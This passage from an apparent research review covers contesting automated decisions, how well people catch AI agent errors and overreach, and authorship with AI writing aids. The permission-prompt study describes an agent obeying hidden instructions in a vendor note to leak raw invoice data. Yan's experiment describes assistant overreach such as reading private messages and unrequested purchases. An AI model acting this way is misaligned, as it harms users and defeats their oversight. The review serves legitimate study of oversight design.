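The lower standard also makes explanations more useful. An applicant who could get a loan by asking for 38 more has no proof that the refusal was wrong, but has a fair reason to ask someone to review it. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that such conflicts can be a starting point, but consider them a very weak signal because most models make errors somewhere.

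Huang and Grote see more value in counterfactuals when the complaint is discrimination. Suppose a rejected job applicant learns that the employer's model would have offered an interview if the applicant had been white. This shows that the model relied on something it should not have used, though it doesn't show whether the applicant would have done the job well, and so whether the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set such ethical grounds aside, which explains much of the difference between the two accounts.

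The right counterfactual is hard to get because many can be true at once, and an employer could choose to disclose a harmless one, such as that a PhD would have secured the interview. Checking every possibility is also hard, because being a white man might make a difference even if being white or being a man separately does not. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,023 combinations to test.

Huang and Grote propose letting applicants put a limited number of their own questions to the model. Unlimited questions could let outsiders copy the model or infer private information about other people. Applicants would also need help from case workers with legal and technical knowledge. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a man with bipolar disorder who was rejected for service jobs after taking personality tests. His rejections led to a discrimination lawsuit. Without a case worker, an applicant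 in his position might never think to ask about the test. Case workers would add to the cost, and Huang and Grote leave open how much is reasonable.

### What people may challenge

Correcting one file leaves the rule that produced the decision in place. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 real disputes and found that people also challenge how a system works, where an organisation uses it, how the organisation behaves, and the infrastructure behind it. Disputes often began with one harmful decision and widened to the design or the institution. For example, the Dutch childcare benefits system treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, so a parent whose file was accurate could still have had good reason to object.

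People disagree about how much of this the word "contestability" covers. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics framework, from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals, and found disagreement on most of the basic questions:

- **Why it matters.** Some submissions treated contestability as valuable in itself, while others saw it as a way to achieve fairness, accountability or autonomy.
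- **What people can contest.** Besides an algorithm's use or output, many submissions wanted people to be able to challenge its design, its training data, or its effects on whole groups.
- **Who can contest.** Several wanted groups or representatives to be able to act for the people affected. One would have included people whom an algorithm might affect in future.
- **Who reviews.** Some suggested that the organisation review its own decision, and others wanted a regulator, ombudsman or court. Adobe warned that internal review could burden small businesses. National Australia Bank warned that human reviewers could introduce bias.

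Most submissions described an appeal after the decision, like an appeal against a human official's decision. Only a few discussed systems with built-in ways to object. Independent oversight was a particularly popular suggestion. The submissions came mainly from universities and companies, so they are weak evidence of what people with the most to lose would want.

Lyons and colleagues use Australia's "robodebt" system to show the limits of individual appeals. The government automatically matched welfare payments with tax returns, sent people debt notices, and left them to prove they owed nothing. Some people had their debts overturned on grounds that applied to the whole system, but the government kept using it. Many others never contested their notices.

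### Who hears the challenge

In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) divides an ideal challenge into six steps. The table applies them to the applicant with the wrong income and adds an obstacle she might meet at each step.

| Step | In the loan example | Possible obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discover the harm | She learns that a model refused her | The letter doesn't mention a model |
| 2. Get an explanation | The bank tells her that her income was too low | The bank gives no figure |
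| 3. Consider a challenge | She compares her payslip with the file | She has no access to the file |
| 4. Argue against the decision | She sends the payslip and asks for a rerun | The form accepts no documents |
| 5. Hear the justification | The bank cites its responsible lending policy | The bank only repeats its explanation |
| 6. Get a resolution | A reviewer reruns the application and approves it | The reviewer can't change the decision |

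Diakopoulos separates explanation from justification. The bank explains a refusal by reporting that the applicant's debts were too high for her income. It justifies the refusal by arguing that its lending policy protects people from debts they can't afford. The applicant can dispute the explanation with facts, such as a payslip. To dispute the justification, she needs a competing principle, such as a norm of fair lending that should override the policy. The formal account of Freiesleben and colleagues helps her dispute the facts but not the policy.

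Diakopoulos stresses that real disputes depend on who has the power to compel answers. Pi and colleagues found that institutions avoid giving answers by denying responsibility, playing down the harm, restricting who can complain, defending the algorithm, withholding information, or making small and slow concessions. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". Idaho claimed that its formula for setting Medicaid budgets was a trade secret, in a dispute that Pi and colleagues follow over fourteen years. Their study can't show how often institutions resist, because they relied on public sources and chose varied, well-documented cases, which would rarely include complaints that an organisation settled quietly.

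Even a cooperative institution may have nothing useful to disclose. Brandes (2026) points out in *Record Sufficiency* that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never recorded, and lists ten questions that the record of a decision should answer. Online platforms report content restrictions to a public EU database in a standard format that fully answers four of these questions, partly answers two, and omits four, including how to challenge the decision. Of 25 real reports, 18 had no written comment explaining why the content fell under the rule. A language model classified these reports and Brandes checked the results. The notices that platforms send to users may contain more than the reports do. A complete record can also be false, so a reviewer needs access to more than the record.

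Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, sets out three conditions for a fair second look:

- **An accessible way to object.** People know that they can challenge a decision, the process is easy to start, and they can get help.
- **An impartial reviewer.** A company may begin with an internal appeals unit, provided that the unit is separate from the rest of the business and people can take their case to an outside body.
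- **A remedy that fixes the problem.** The reviewer can reverse the decision, gives reasons and, where appropriate, compensates the person.

Abiri also proposes safeguards for each stage, warning that review without them would be only for show. The institution should publish short deadlines, and its silence should not count as a refusal. The company whose decision is under review should not control which cases the reviewer hears or which records the reviewer sees. A public register should list appeals, their outcomes and any resulting rule changes.

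Abiri's main concern is legitimacy, meaning whether people accept that an institution exercises its power rightfully. The argument draws on research showing that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they have a say and receive clear reasons. This is a good reason to offer a fair process, but a polite and well-explained review could also lead people to accept a wrong decision. Applicants' satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a review works. The public register would be better evidence, because it would show whether appeals ever succeed.

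Institutions may reply that an employee already checks the model's decisions. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that discussions of human oversight usually centre on this operator and neglect the person affected by the decision. An operator may judge carefully and still leave that person no room to understand, question or reshape the decision. The paper is philosophical and mainly about life-shaping choices such as careers, but its argument also applies to the loan example. A conscientious loan officer sees an income of 2,400 and a score of 0.74, finds them consistent, and confirms the refusal. The applicant knows that the income figure is out of date, but nobody has asked her about it.

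### Choices that never reach a reviewer

Interface designers can fairly reply that most everyday AI choices will never reach a reviewer. Nobody will appeal over a seat in row C or a small booking fee, and no institution could hear all the appeals if people did. Even for important decisions, Freiesleben and colleagues expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than go to court. Many people never object. If one in twenty wrongly refused applicants appealed, a perfect reviewer would still leave 95% of the mistakes in place. Those who don't appeal may also have the least time, money or knowledge. Lyons and colleagues accordingly call contestability the last line of defence and favour careful design from the start, including contestability by design.

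The loan example partly supports the designers. Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual would reveal a wrong record only by luck, and that a bank could much more easily show applicants their records and ask whether they are correct. If the bank had done this before running the model, the applicant would have corrected 2,400 to 3,400 and got her loan without an appeal. Showing applicants their records would also help people who would never have complained.

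The bank would still decide what appears on that screen. It has a reason to let applicants correct their income, because accurate data helps it lend to the right people. It has much less reason to let them dispute the threshold of 0.8 or the use of a personality test. If the bank ignored the corrected income, the applicant would need someone outside the bank who could order a rerun.

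## Do people catch mistakes and overreach when these are shown?

Showing loan applicants their own records works because people know what they earn and will spot a wrong figure. Supervising an agent is harder because the mistake may be one line in a long trace, and people may not know the right answer, since they used the agent to find it. Yet the arguments for visible boundaries, editable outputs and fewer prompts all depend on people noticing mistakes and overreach. Several experiments from 2026 tested whether they do.

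### Reviewing a finished task

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm familiar with agents. One panel of the interface lists the plan, the actions under each step, a summary of each group of actions and the final answer. The other shows the live browser and a series of screenshots, and an icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot.

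In the first study, people ran three tasks at the same time. They could step in or try again, but many still ended up with a wrong result.

| Task | Wrong results | A mistake people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 | The log reported three items in the basket, but there were two |
| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to a file | 5 of 10 | The agent did not scroll down to the appetiser section |
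| Work out what annual aquarium passes would save a family | 10 of 12 | The agent estimated a youth price it could not find |

The agent estimated the youth price in six of the aquarium runs. Three people noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two of the twelve noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Some people ignored warning signs they saw. One noticed that the agent was not on the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." The researchers counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the person had asked for something else, so these figures leave out most unstated assumptions.

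The second study tested three shorter ways to present an agent's finished run. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, judged whether the agent's answers were correct.

| Summary | What it shows | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
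| Citation | A short justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | Requirements the answer must meet, and assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary had its own three tasks, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. People's comments help explain the low score for flowcharts. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart shows a sensible series of steps but leaves out the mistake inside one of them. The specification made people check the answer against the request, but some lost track of how the agent had reached it. People using the specification went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation.

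For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a red cross if the evidence contradicted it, or a yellow question mark if it was unclear. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the passage and the highlighted screenshot behind it. Twelve new people judged four finished tasks with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per task and could search the web freely.

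Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. When people correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 270.8 seconds with the ordinary trace and 229.6 with the new interface, and the spread was 61.7 seconds:

g = (229.6 − 270.8) / 61.7 ≈ −0.67

A correction for small samples brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

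| Measure | Ordinary trace | New interface | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time when people found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time on all tasks | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence on all tasks (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 | −1.19 to 2.51 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

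Only the last interval excludes zero, and it barely does so. Even the gain in speed is therefore uncertain.

The gain in accuracy was two verdicts, 37 correct out of 48 instead of 35. The study's averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface. The list of requirements and assumptions therefore did not help this group catch more errors.

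The new interface also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right to accept an answer. With the ordinary trace, confidence averaged 5.05 when they were right to accept and 3.64 when they were wrong to, so doubt was a useful warning. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82.

The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand and followed the agent's own account, so people saw a tick even when the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement. In a real product, a model would have to write the annotations and could add its own mistakes.

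The study is a weaker test of listing assumptions because its questions had one correct answer, whereas the parent buying museum tickets would be looking for a choice that didn't suit the family. Participants said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life than in the study, and three disagreed with some of them and would have changed them.

### Mistakes that show up in the layout

A diagram helped much more in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The study's prototype, Trace2Flow, turns a finished run into a graph in which each box is a step and each line shows data passing between steps. Users can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, and can run the step again. Twenty regular users of agents reviewed finished runs with and without the graph. In 15 of 23 sessions with the graph, they correctly judged whether the agent had completed the task, compared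 with 7 of 23 without it.

This seems to contradict the Magentic-UI result, where the flowchart was the worst of the three summaries. The results probably differ because people had to find different kinds of mistakes.

| What went wrong | Correct without the graph | Correct with the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups of articles went to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Non-fiction books never reached their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
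| The agent read the old customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| The agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first two mistakes changed the shape of the graph. One participant saw two branches where the task needed three. The third appeared only as a missing line between two boxes, which most people overlooked. The fictional place didn't change the graph, because the agent had carried out the right steps but made a bad judgement within one of them. Many of the mistakes in the Magentic-UI studies were of this kind.

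People did better when they compared sources, for instance by checking the prompt against the output. They reached a correct verdict in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, compared with 1 of 10 when they looked only at the agent's output and 0 of 2 when they looked only at the graph. More careful people may have chosen to compare sources, so these results don't prove that comparing them caused the success. A larger limitation is that every run contained an error. A person who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study can't show whether the graph led to more false alarms.

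In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed how people checked a coding agent's work, step by step, to see where the checking failed. They asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the supplied checks in two others. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, meaning that it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. The instructions warned people that these checks covered only basic functions.

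People fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. They had not simply skipped the review. In 65 cases they did some checking of their own, but much of it could not have exposed the defect:

| Stage reached | Cases |
|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 of 71 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
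| Fixed the defect | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check the code" would not. To run the refund test, a person has to think that refunds might be handled wrongly.

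An obvious failure made people more careful, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had just six people, so the comparison is only suggestive. Success also depended heavily on the task, ranging from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refunds.

Watching an agent live is also difficult. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs. Supervision helped them avoid some of the manipulation, but eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so fast. They also became more vulnerable to manipulative elements outside the agent's immediate path.

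Reading just the agent's final report is quicker, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a reader could reconstruct only about a fifth of the action log from the report. The share was no lower in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader can't treat a thin report as a warning.

### Approving an action with its history

Judging one action before it runs may be easier than reviewing a whole task afterwards, but a permission prompt usually shows only the next step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent follows hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has approved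 the recipient, the agent may send files, and the file name is unremarkable. Sending it would break the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, puts that history into the prompt. It quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact file and recipient, and states the combined effect in plain words: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Links lead to the events behind the statement. Separate software records those events, so the prompt doesn't depend on the agent's account of its own work. The user has to judge whether the action breaks the restriction, because the prompt doesn't include that conclusion.

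The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned each to one of four interfaces, each showing more information than the one before. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's restriction.

| Interface | What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
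| Exact action | The description and the action's precise details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | All of that, the original restriction and every event in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | The same facts as the log, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell by 30.8 percentage points from the first interface to the last. Approvals of harmless requests fell by only about 6 points, so people had become better at telling the two apart and were not just refusing more.

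Most of the improvement, 22.5 points, came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, so only the last 8.3 points can be due to better organisation. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimated that effect at −7.9 points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8), which is compatible with anything from a large benefit to a slight harm. When a violation depended on links across several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with the log and the same number with the ledger.

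Compared with the conventional prompt, the ledger doubled the median decision time and raised the workload score by more than half. Whether the extra safety is worth this effort depends on how often unsafe requests occur. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and ten are unsafe. At the study's rates, people with the ledger would refuse about three more unsafe requests and 58 more harmless ones, and would spend nearly five more hours on decisions. These rates would probably not hold, because people have more reason to stop reading when one request in a hundred is unsafe than when every other one is.

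Participants also saw only correct statements about what each action would do, whereas a deployed system would have to work out the effects itself. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and marked the other six as uncertain for lack of evidence. The researchers then let it block both flagged and uncertain actions without asking anyone. One small open model had carried out forbidden actions in 52 of 120 runs with harmful instructions, and blocking cut this to six. With blocking, the model completed 100 of 120 harmless runs, down from 104.

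These results are better than those from any of the four interfaces, although the tests were too different for a direct comparison. The results also depended on complete records. When some events were missing, blocking every uncertain action reduced the share of harmless runs completed to 76.7%. The software also needs a restriction to enforce. The user with the invoices had stated one, but the parent never told the museum agent to avoid resellers.

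### Letting people write the rules

If people decide poorly when prompts interrupt them, they might do better by setting limits beforehand. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and personal admin. The assistant attempted 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

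The study compared three designs:

- With per-action approval, the person allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- With automatic review, a model let eight actions run and passed ten to the person.
- With user-written rules, the person first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

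Yan set the model's decisions and each action's category before the study, so a misclassification during a session could not affect the results.

| Result | Per-action approval | Automatic review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

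User-written rules gave the least protection. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut the number of prompts but did not reliably reduce total time. The assistant completed most of the necessary actions under all three designs.

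The rules did so little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 35 people in this group faced 245 attempts at overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them, which accounted for most of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

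In the other two groups, people's decisions also determined whether overreach actions ran. The reviewing model passed all seven overreach actions to the person, and people in the per-action approval group saw every action. Of the 386 overreach actions that ran across the experiment, people had approved 371 after reading a plain description of each.

Some of those approvals were probably not mistakes. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned tasks didn't call for it, but people are entitled to accept help they didn't ask for. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight. Excluding that call, people still approved 32% of overreach prompts with per-action approval, 40% with automatic review and 61% with their own rules. The 61% figure covers only people who had chosen "ask" for the category, so it isn't evidence that writing rules made anyone more permissive.

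Private information is the clearest case, because none of the necessary tasks required access to it. A "never" rule would have blocked both attempts without interfering with those tasks. Only 10 of 35 people chose it, while 23 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let the assistant read their private messages. "Ask" was a reasonable choice, since people could not have known in advance that no useful request would come up, but it did not work as a limit. People also changed their minds. Before the simulated day began, Yan had asked them what the assistant should be allowed to do. In 56 cases, a person who had answered "never" to an example of an overreach action later received a prompt for that action, and in 24 of those cases the person approved it.

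Assignment to the groups was random only at first. Yan later recruited extra people just for the group that wrote rules, to bring its size closer to the others, and these people may have differed from the earlier ones. Among the 94 people who joined before this change, the gap between user-written rules and per-action approval was larger, at 25.0 points (9.8 to 40.2), so the extra recruits don't explain the result. However, only 16 of those 94 people were in the rules group. Participants may also have been more relaxed because the day was simulated, with no real money or messages at stake.

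### Feeling in control and being protected

The people who wrote their own rules had no reason to suspect that they were less protected. After the simulated day, Yan asked everyone how much in control they had felt. Ratings were high in all three groups and did not differ reliably between them. The other ratings, including those for effort and for understanding what each decision allowed, did not differ reliably either.

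This makes sense if people judge their control by whether the system consulted them. A prompt gives them a say whether or not they use it well, and they get no feedback on what they let through. For example, a parent who approves the museum payment feels in control at the time and doesn't discover the mistake until Saturday.

Feedback made little difference to how confident programmers felt in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. Afterwards they fixed 18 of 35 defects, compared with 10 of 36 before, perhaps partly through practice, but their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Across both halves, when they missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of 43 cases.

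High ratings for control or confidence are therefore poor evidence that an interface protects people. A company could raise them by adding prompts that nobody reads. Yet much of the support for visible and editable systems consists of such ratings. The musicians who preferred Mutelier and the office workers who felt more involved with Sidecar described their experience accurately, and their answers have value because people may reasonably want a say even when it doesn't improve the result.

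Dissanayake and colleagues also asked people how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work, and this kind of self-report was more useful. Sixteen people had fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. Comparisons between people were uninformative because some people rate themselves highly on everything. An interface could therefore get more useful information by asking people whether they had checked a result more carefully than usual, instead of asking whether they were sure of it.

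### Consequences for the three designs

The evidence for visibility is strongest where people see a specific fact beside a specific decision. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 points when Hossain and colleagues added the details, the restriction and the history. No comparable result supports longer traces or lists of ticks. For the museum tickets, this favours a payment prompt that reads "Saturday, from a reseller, booking fee included" over a better record of the agent's steps. The experiments mostly asked people to find factual errors or breaches of a stated rule. Nobody has yet measured how often people catch a choice that is merely wrong for them. That should be easier, because they already know what they want.

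Editable outputs help people correct mistakes, but most failures happen earlier, when people don't notice the mistake. In the programming study, people fixed the defect in 26 of the 30 cases where they recognised one. In most of the other cases, they didn't recognise the defect. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of ways to oversee screen-operating agents that points in the same direction. The choice of method affected how many problematic actions people were exposed to more than it affected their ability to correct them.

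That also supports limits that software enforces, provided that they decide whether an action goes ahead, which an "ask" rule leaves to the user. Firmer limits can also block actions the user needs. If the reviewing model in Yan's experiment had blocked all ten actions it was unsure about, it would have stopped every case of overreach, but the user would have missed the ride to the airport. Yan suggests narrower rules to avoid this. For example, after the user approves several messages to the same person, the system could offer to allow messages to that person and keep asking about everyone else. The user would have to confirm the new rule, which guards against the system learning a permission from careless clicks. Yan also suggests that before people choose an "ask" rule, the system show them which actions they would be asked to approve.

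None of these studies was large enough to settle whether a better display helps people catch more mistakes and overreach. If the ledger does reduce unsafe approvals from 32.5% to 24.2%, a trial would need roughly 450 unsafe requests per interface to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hossain and colleagues had 120 per interface, from 20 people who each reviewed six. Reaching 450 at that rate would take at least 75 people per interface, and more in practice, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

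A convincing trial would randomly assign people to one of three designs and have them use an agent for their own shopping, travel or office work over several weeks, with real money and real messages. The first design would show a plain trace, the second would show the agent's assumptions beside each decision, and the third would set firm limits on the agent with few prompts. Most of the agent's actions would be harmless, as in ordinary use. The researchers would record what people wanted before the agent started, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether an unstated assumption suited a person or the person had failed to notice it. They would score each design on the errors and overreach people caught, the harmless actions people refused, and the time people spent.

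## Does showing the AI's part keep people the authors of their work?

An AI system can do a task without mistakes and still leave people unsure whether the result is theirs. Suppose the parent who bought the museum tickets writes to the school board in favour of standardised tests, using an assistant that offers to finish each sentence. The parent reads the suggestions, accepts some, changes a few words and signs the letter.

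Studies often conflate three questions about such a letter. The first is whether the parent feels that it is theirs, which is called psychological ownership and is measured with questionnaires. The second is whether the parent produced it, by choosing the words and doing the work. Software can partly measure this by logging which text came from the AI. The third is whether the parent formed the views in the letter or picked them up from the suggestions, and nobody can tell without knowing what the parent thought beforehand.

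People can hold the views in a text they didn't write, as politicians do when they deliver speeches written by others. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier finding by Draxler and colleagues, the "AI ghostwriter" effect. As the AI contributed more, people felt less ownership of the text but still called themselves its authors.

In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 creative writers, half of them professionals, and found that they based their sense of ownership on style, ideas or effort. Each had used one of three systems that worked identically but presented the AI as a partner, a tool or a kind of magic. The partner version drew writers' attention to the ideas the AI had contributed. Carrera and colleagues also cite research in which academic writers cared most about owning the ideas, and creative writers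 about owning the language. An AI-suggested sentence may therefore weaken a novelist's sense of ownership more than a scientist's.

### Less work and less ownership

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) had 176 people each write three business texts of at least 200 words. In two of the tasks, the writer could click a button to get one suggested sentence, which appeared in grey. Pressing Tab accepted the sentence and turned it black. After each task, people rated their ownership of the text, their responsibility for it, their personal connection to it, and their emotional connection to it. The ownership score was the average of these four ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

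| Task | Help from the AI | Ownership compared with the email | Workload compared with the email | Share of text from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email proposing a partnership | None | – | – | None |
| Proposal for a product feature | Suggested next sentences | −1.03 | −0.88 | About 31% |
| Cover letter for a job | Suggestions from "Emma", a style and tone coach | −0.85 | −0.91 | About 28% |

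Workload and quality were also rated on seven-point scales. Raters scored the proposals 0.28 points lower in quality than the emails and found no clear difference for the cover letters. So people did less work for text of similar quality but felt it was less their own.

Each kind of help was paired with a different kind of text, so the tasks themselves may explain part of the drop. The study is also a weak test of coaching. The interface introduced Emma as a coach, but the model's instructions were to continue the letter with exactly one sentence. Much like the ordinary assistant, Emma gave people sentences to accept, not advice. Calling this coaching did not prevent the loss of ownership, but coaching that offers advice might prevent it.

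Zhang and colleagues also tested whether suggestions in the writer's own style would help. They randomly chose half the participants to provide a sample of their writing. A model listed five features of the sample's style, and the assistant tried to match them. Average ownership in this group was 0.43 points higher, but that figure covers all three tasks, including the email that everyone wrote alone. The detailed results show where the gain came from:

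| Task | Gain in ownership with style matching |
|---|---|
| Email, no AI | 0.10 |
| Proposal | 0.34 |
| Cover letter | 0.86 |

Only the gain for cover letters is statistically clear. The small difference for the email is reassuring, because the email was written without AI and style matching could not have affected it. Style matching shrank the gap between the cover letters and the email from 1.23 points to 0.47.

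The same people felt more like authors even though they used more of the AI's text. The AI's share of the text rose by about five percentage points across the three tasks. The email contained no AI text, so the rise in the other two tasks must have been nearer seven points.

This is a problem for anyone who uses ownership scores to judge whether a tool preserves authorship. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a sentence in the writer's own voice feels to the writer like an extension of what they meant to say, and for some people that may be accurate. But a sentence that sounds wrong reminds the writer that it came from the assistant, and style matching removes that reminder. One participant supplied a short story about gardening as a writing sample, and the assistant then described a software tool in the cover letter as "akin to breaths of fresh air revitalizing weary landscapes". The phrase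 matches the story's style, but the participant might not have chosen it for a job application.

A company that tried only to raise ownership scores would therefore have a reason to make the AI's part less visible. Ratings of control, such as the musicians' ratings of Mutelier, have a similar weakness.

### Marking which text came from the AI

Zhang and colleagues' editor marked the AI's part by showing its suggestions in grey while the writer decided whether to accept them. The researchers recommend this marking to designers, but every AI-assisted text in the study had it, so the study can't show whether it helped. Ownership fell by about a point even with the marking. Once the writer accepted a sentence, nothing in the document distinguished it from the rest.

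In *The HaLLMark Effect*, Hoque, Shelton and colleagues (2023) describe an earlier editor they built, which keeps AI-written text highlighted in orange and AI-influenced text in green. A timeline below the text shows when the person wrote, when they prompted the AI and what it returned. According to Carrera and colleagues, this record increased writers' sense of agency and ownership because it made them think about what the AI had contributed. *Visualization for Human-Centered AI Tools* (2024) adds that writers expected the record to help them be open with others about their use of AI.

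These results concern how writers felt and what they expected. A publisher or teacher can also use the record to check who produced what, though it is less reliable for ideas than for words. Zhang and colleagues point out that their log counts only the text a writer accepts from the AI, so it misses ideas that the writer reads in a suggestion and then types in their own words.

### Comments instead of replacement text

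Lou and colleagues tested AnchoredAI, a system that gives writers less text to accept. It attaches short comments to the relevant passages, as a human reviewer would in a shared document. Twenty-two university students each revised four average-quality essays from a US college admissions test, with eight minutes per essay. They used the comments for two essays and a chat window beside the document for the other two. With each interface, they revised one essay for grammar, word choice and style, and the other for structure and argument.

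| Average result | Chat | Comments in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Agreement with "I was in control" | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Words per paste, language task | 199 | 35 |
| Words per paste, structure task | 186 | 69 |
| Share of the essay changed, language task | 22.5% | 6.8% |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 52 | 81 |

Here, students worked harder and felt more like contributors when they pasted less of the AI's text. One said of the chat version, "I kind of just copy-pasted the whole revised essay." Another preferred the comments because they suggested what to do without dictating the wording, which is closer to coaching than anything Emma offered.

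The comments' length, rather than their position, may have made the difference. Comments averaged 29 words and chat replies about 300, so the chat gave students far more text to paste. A chat window that offered only brief advice might have worked just as well. The students were also judging their part in revising strangers' essays, so the study can't show whether the comments would protect people's attachment to a text they had written from the start.

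### Who writes first

*PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies writing whose authorship also matters to the reader. PeerPen helps volunteers reply to people who post about depression or suicidal thoughts in online support groups. It can draft a whole reply or suggest changes to an existing one, each of which the volunteer can accept or ignore. Fifteen people with experience of such groups each used it to answer four or five real posts on a copy of Reddit's interface, then discussed the experience in an interview.

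People who wrote first and then asked for suggestions tended to describe a collaboration. One called it "about a 50-50 effort". Two others felt they had mostly been cleaning up the AI's work, and one of them said it might have helped to write something first. Kim and colleagues conclude that the order of contributions matters more than their proportion.

This is a reasonable reading of a few interviews, but the study didn't measure the effect of order or proportion. Participants combined the two features however they liked on the later posts, and no group had to write first. Order and proportion are also hard to separate, because someone who starts from their own draft will usually end up with more of their own words. One participant rejected both arrangements because she felt that a reply she had not written could not be genuine, however good it was.

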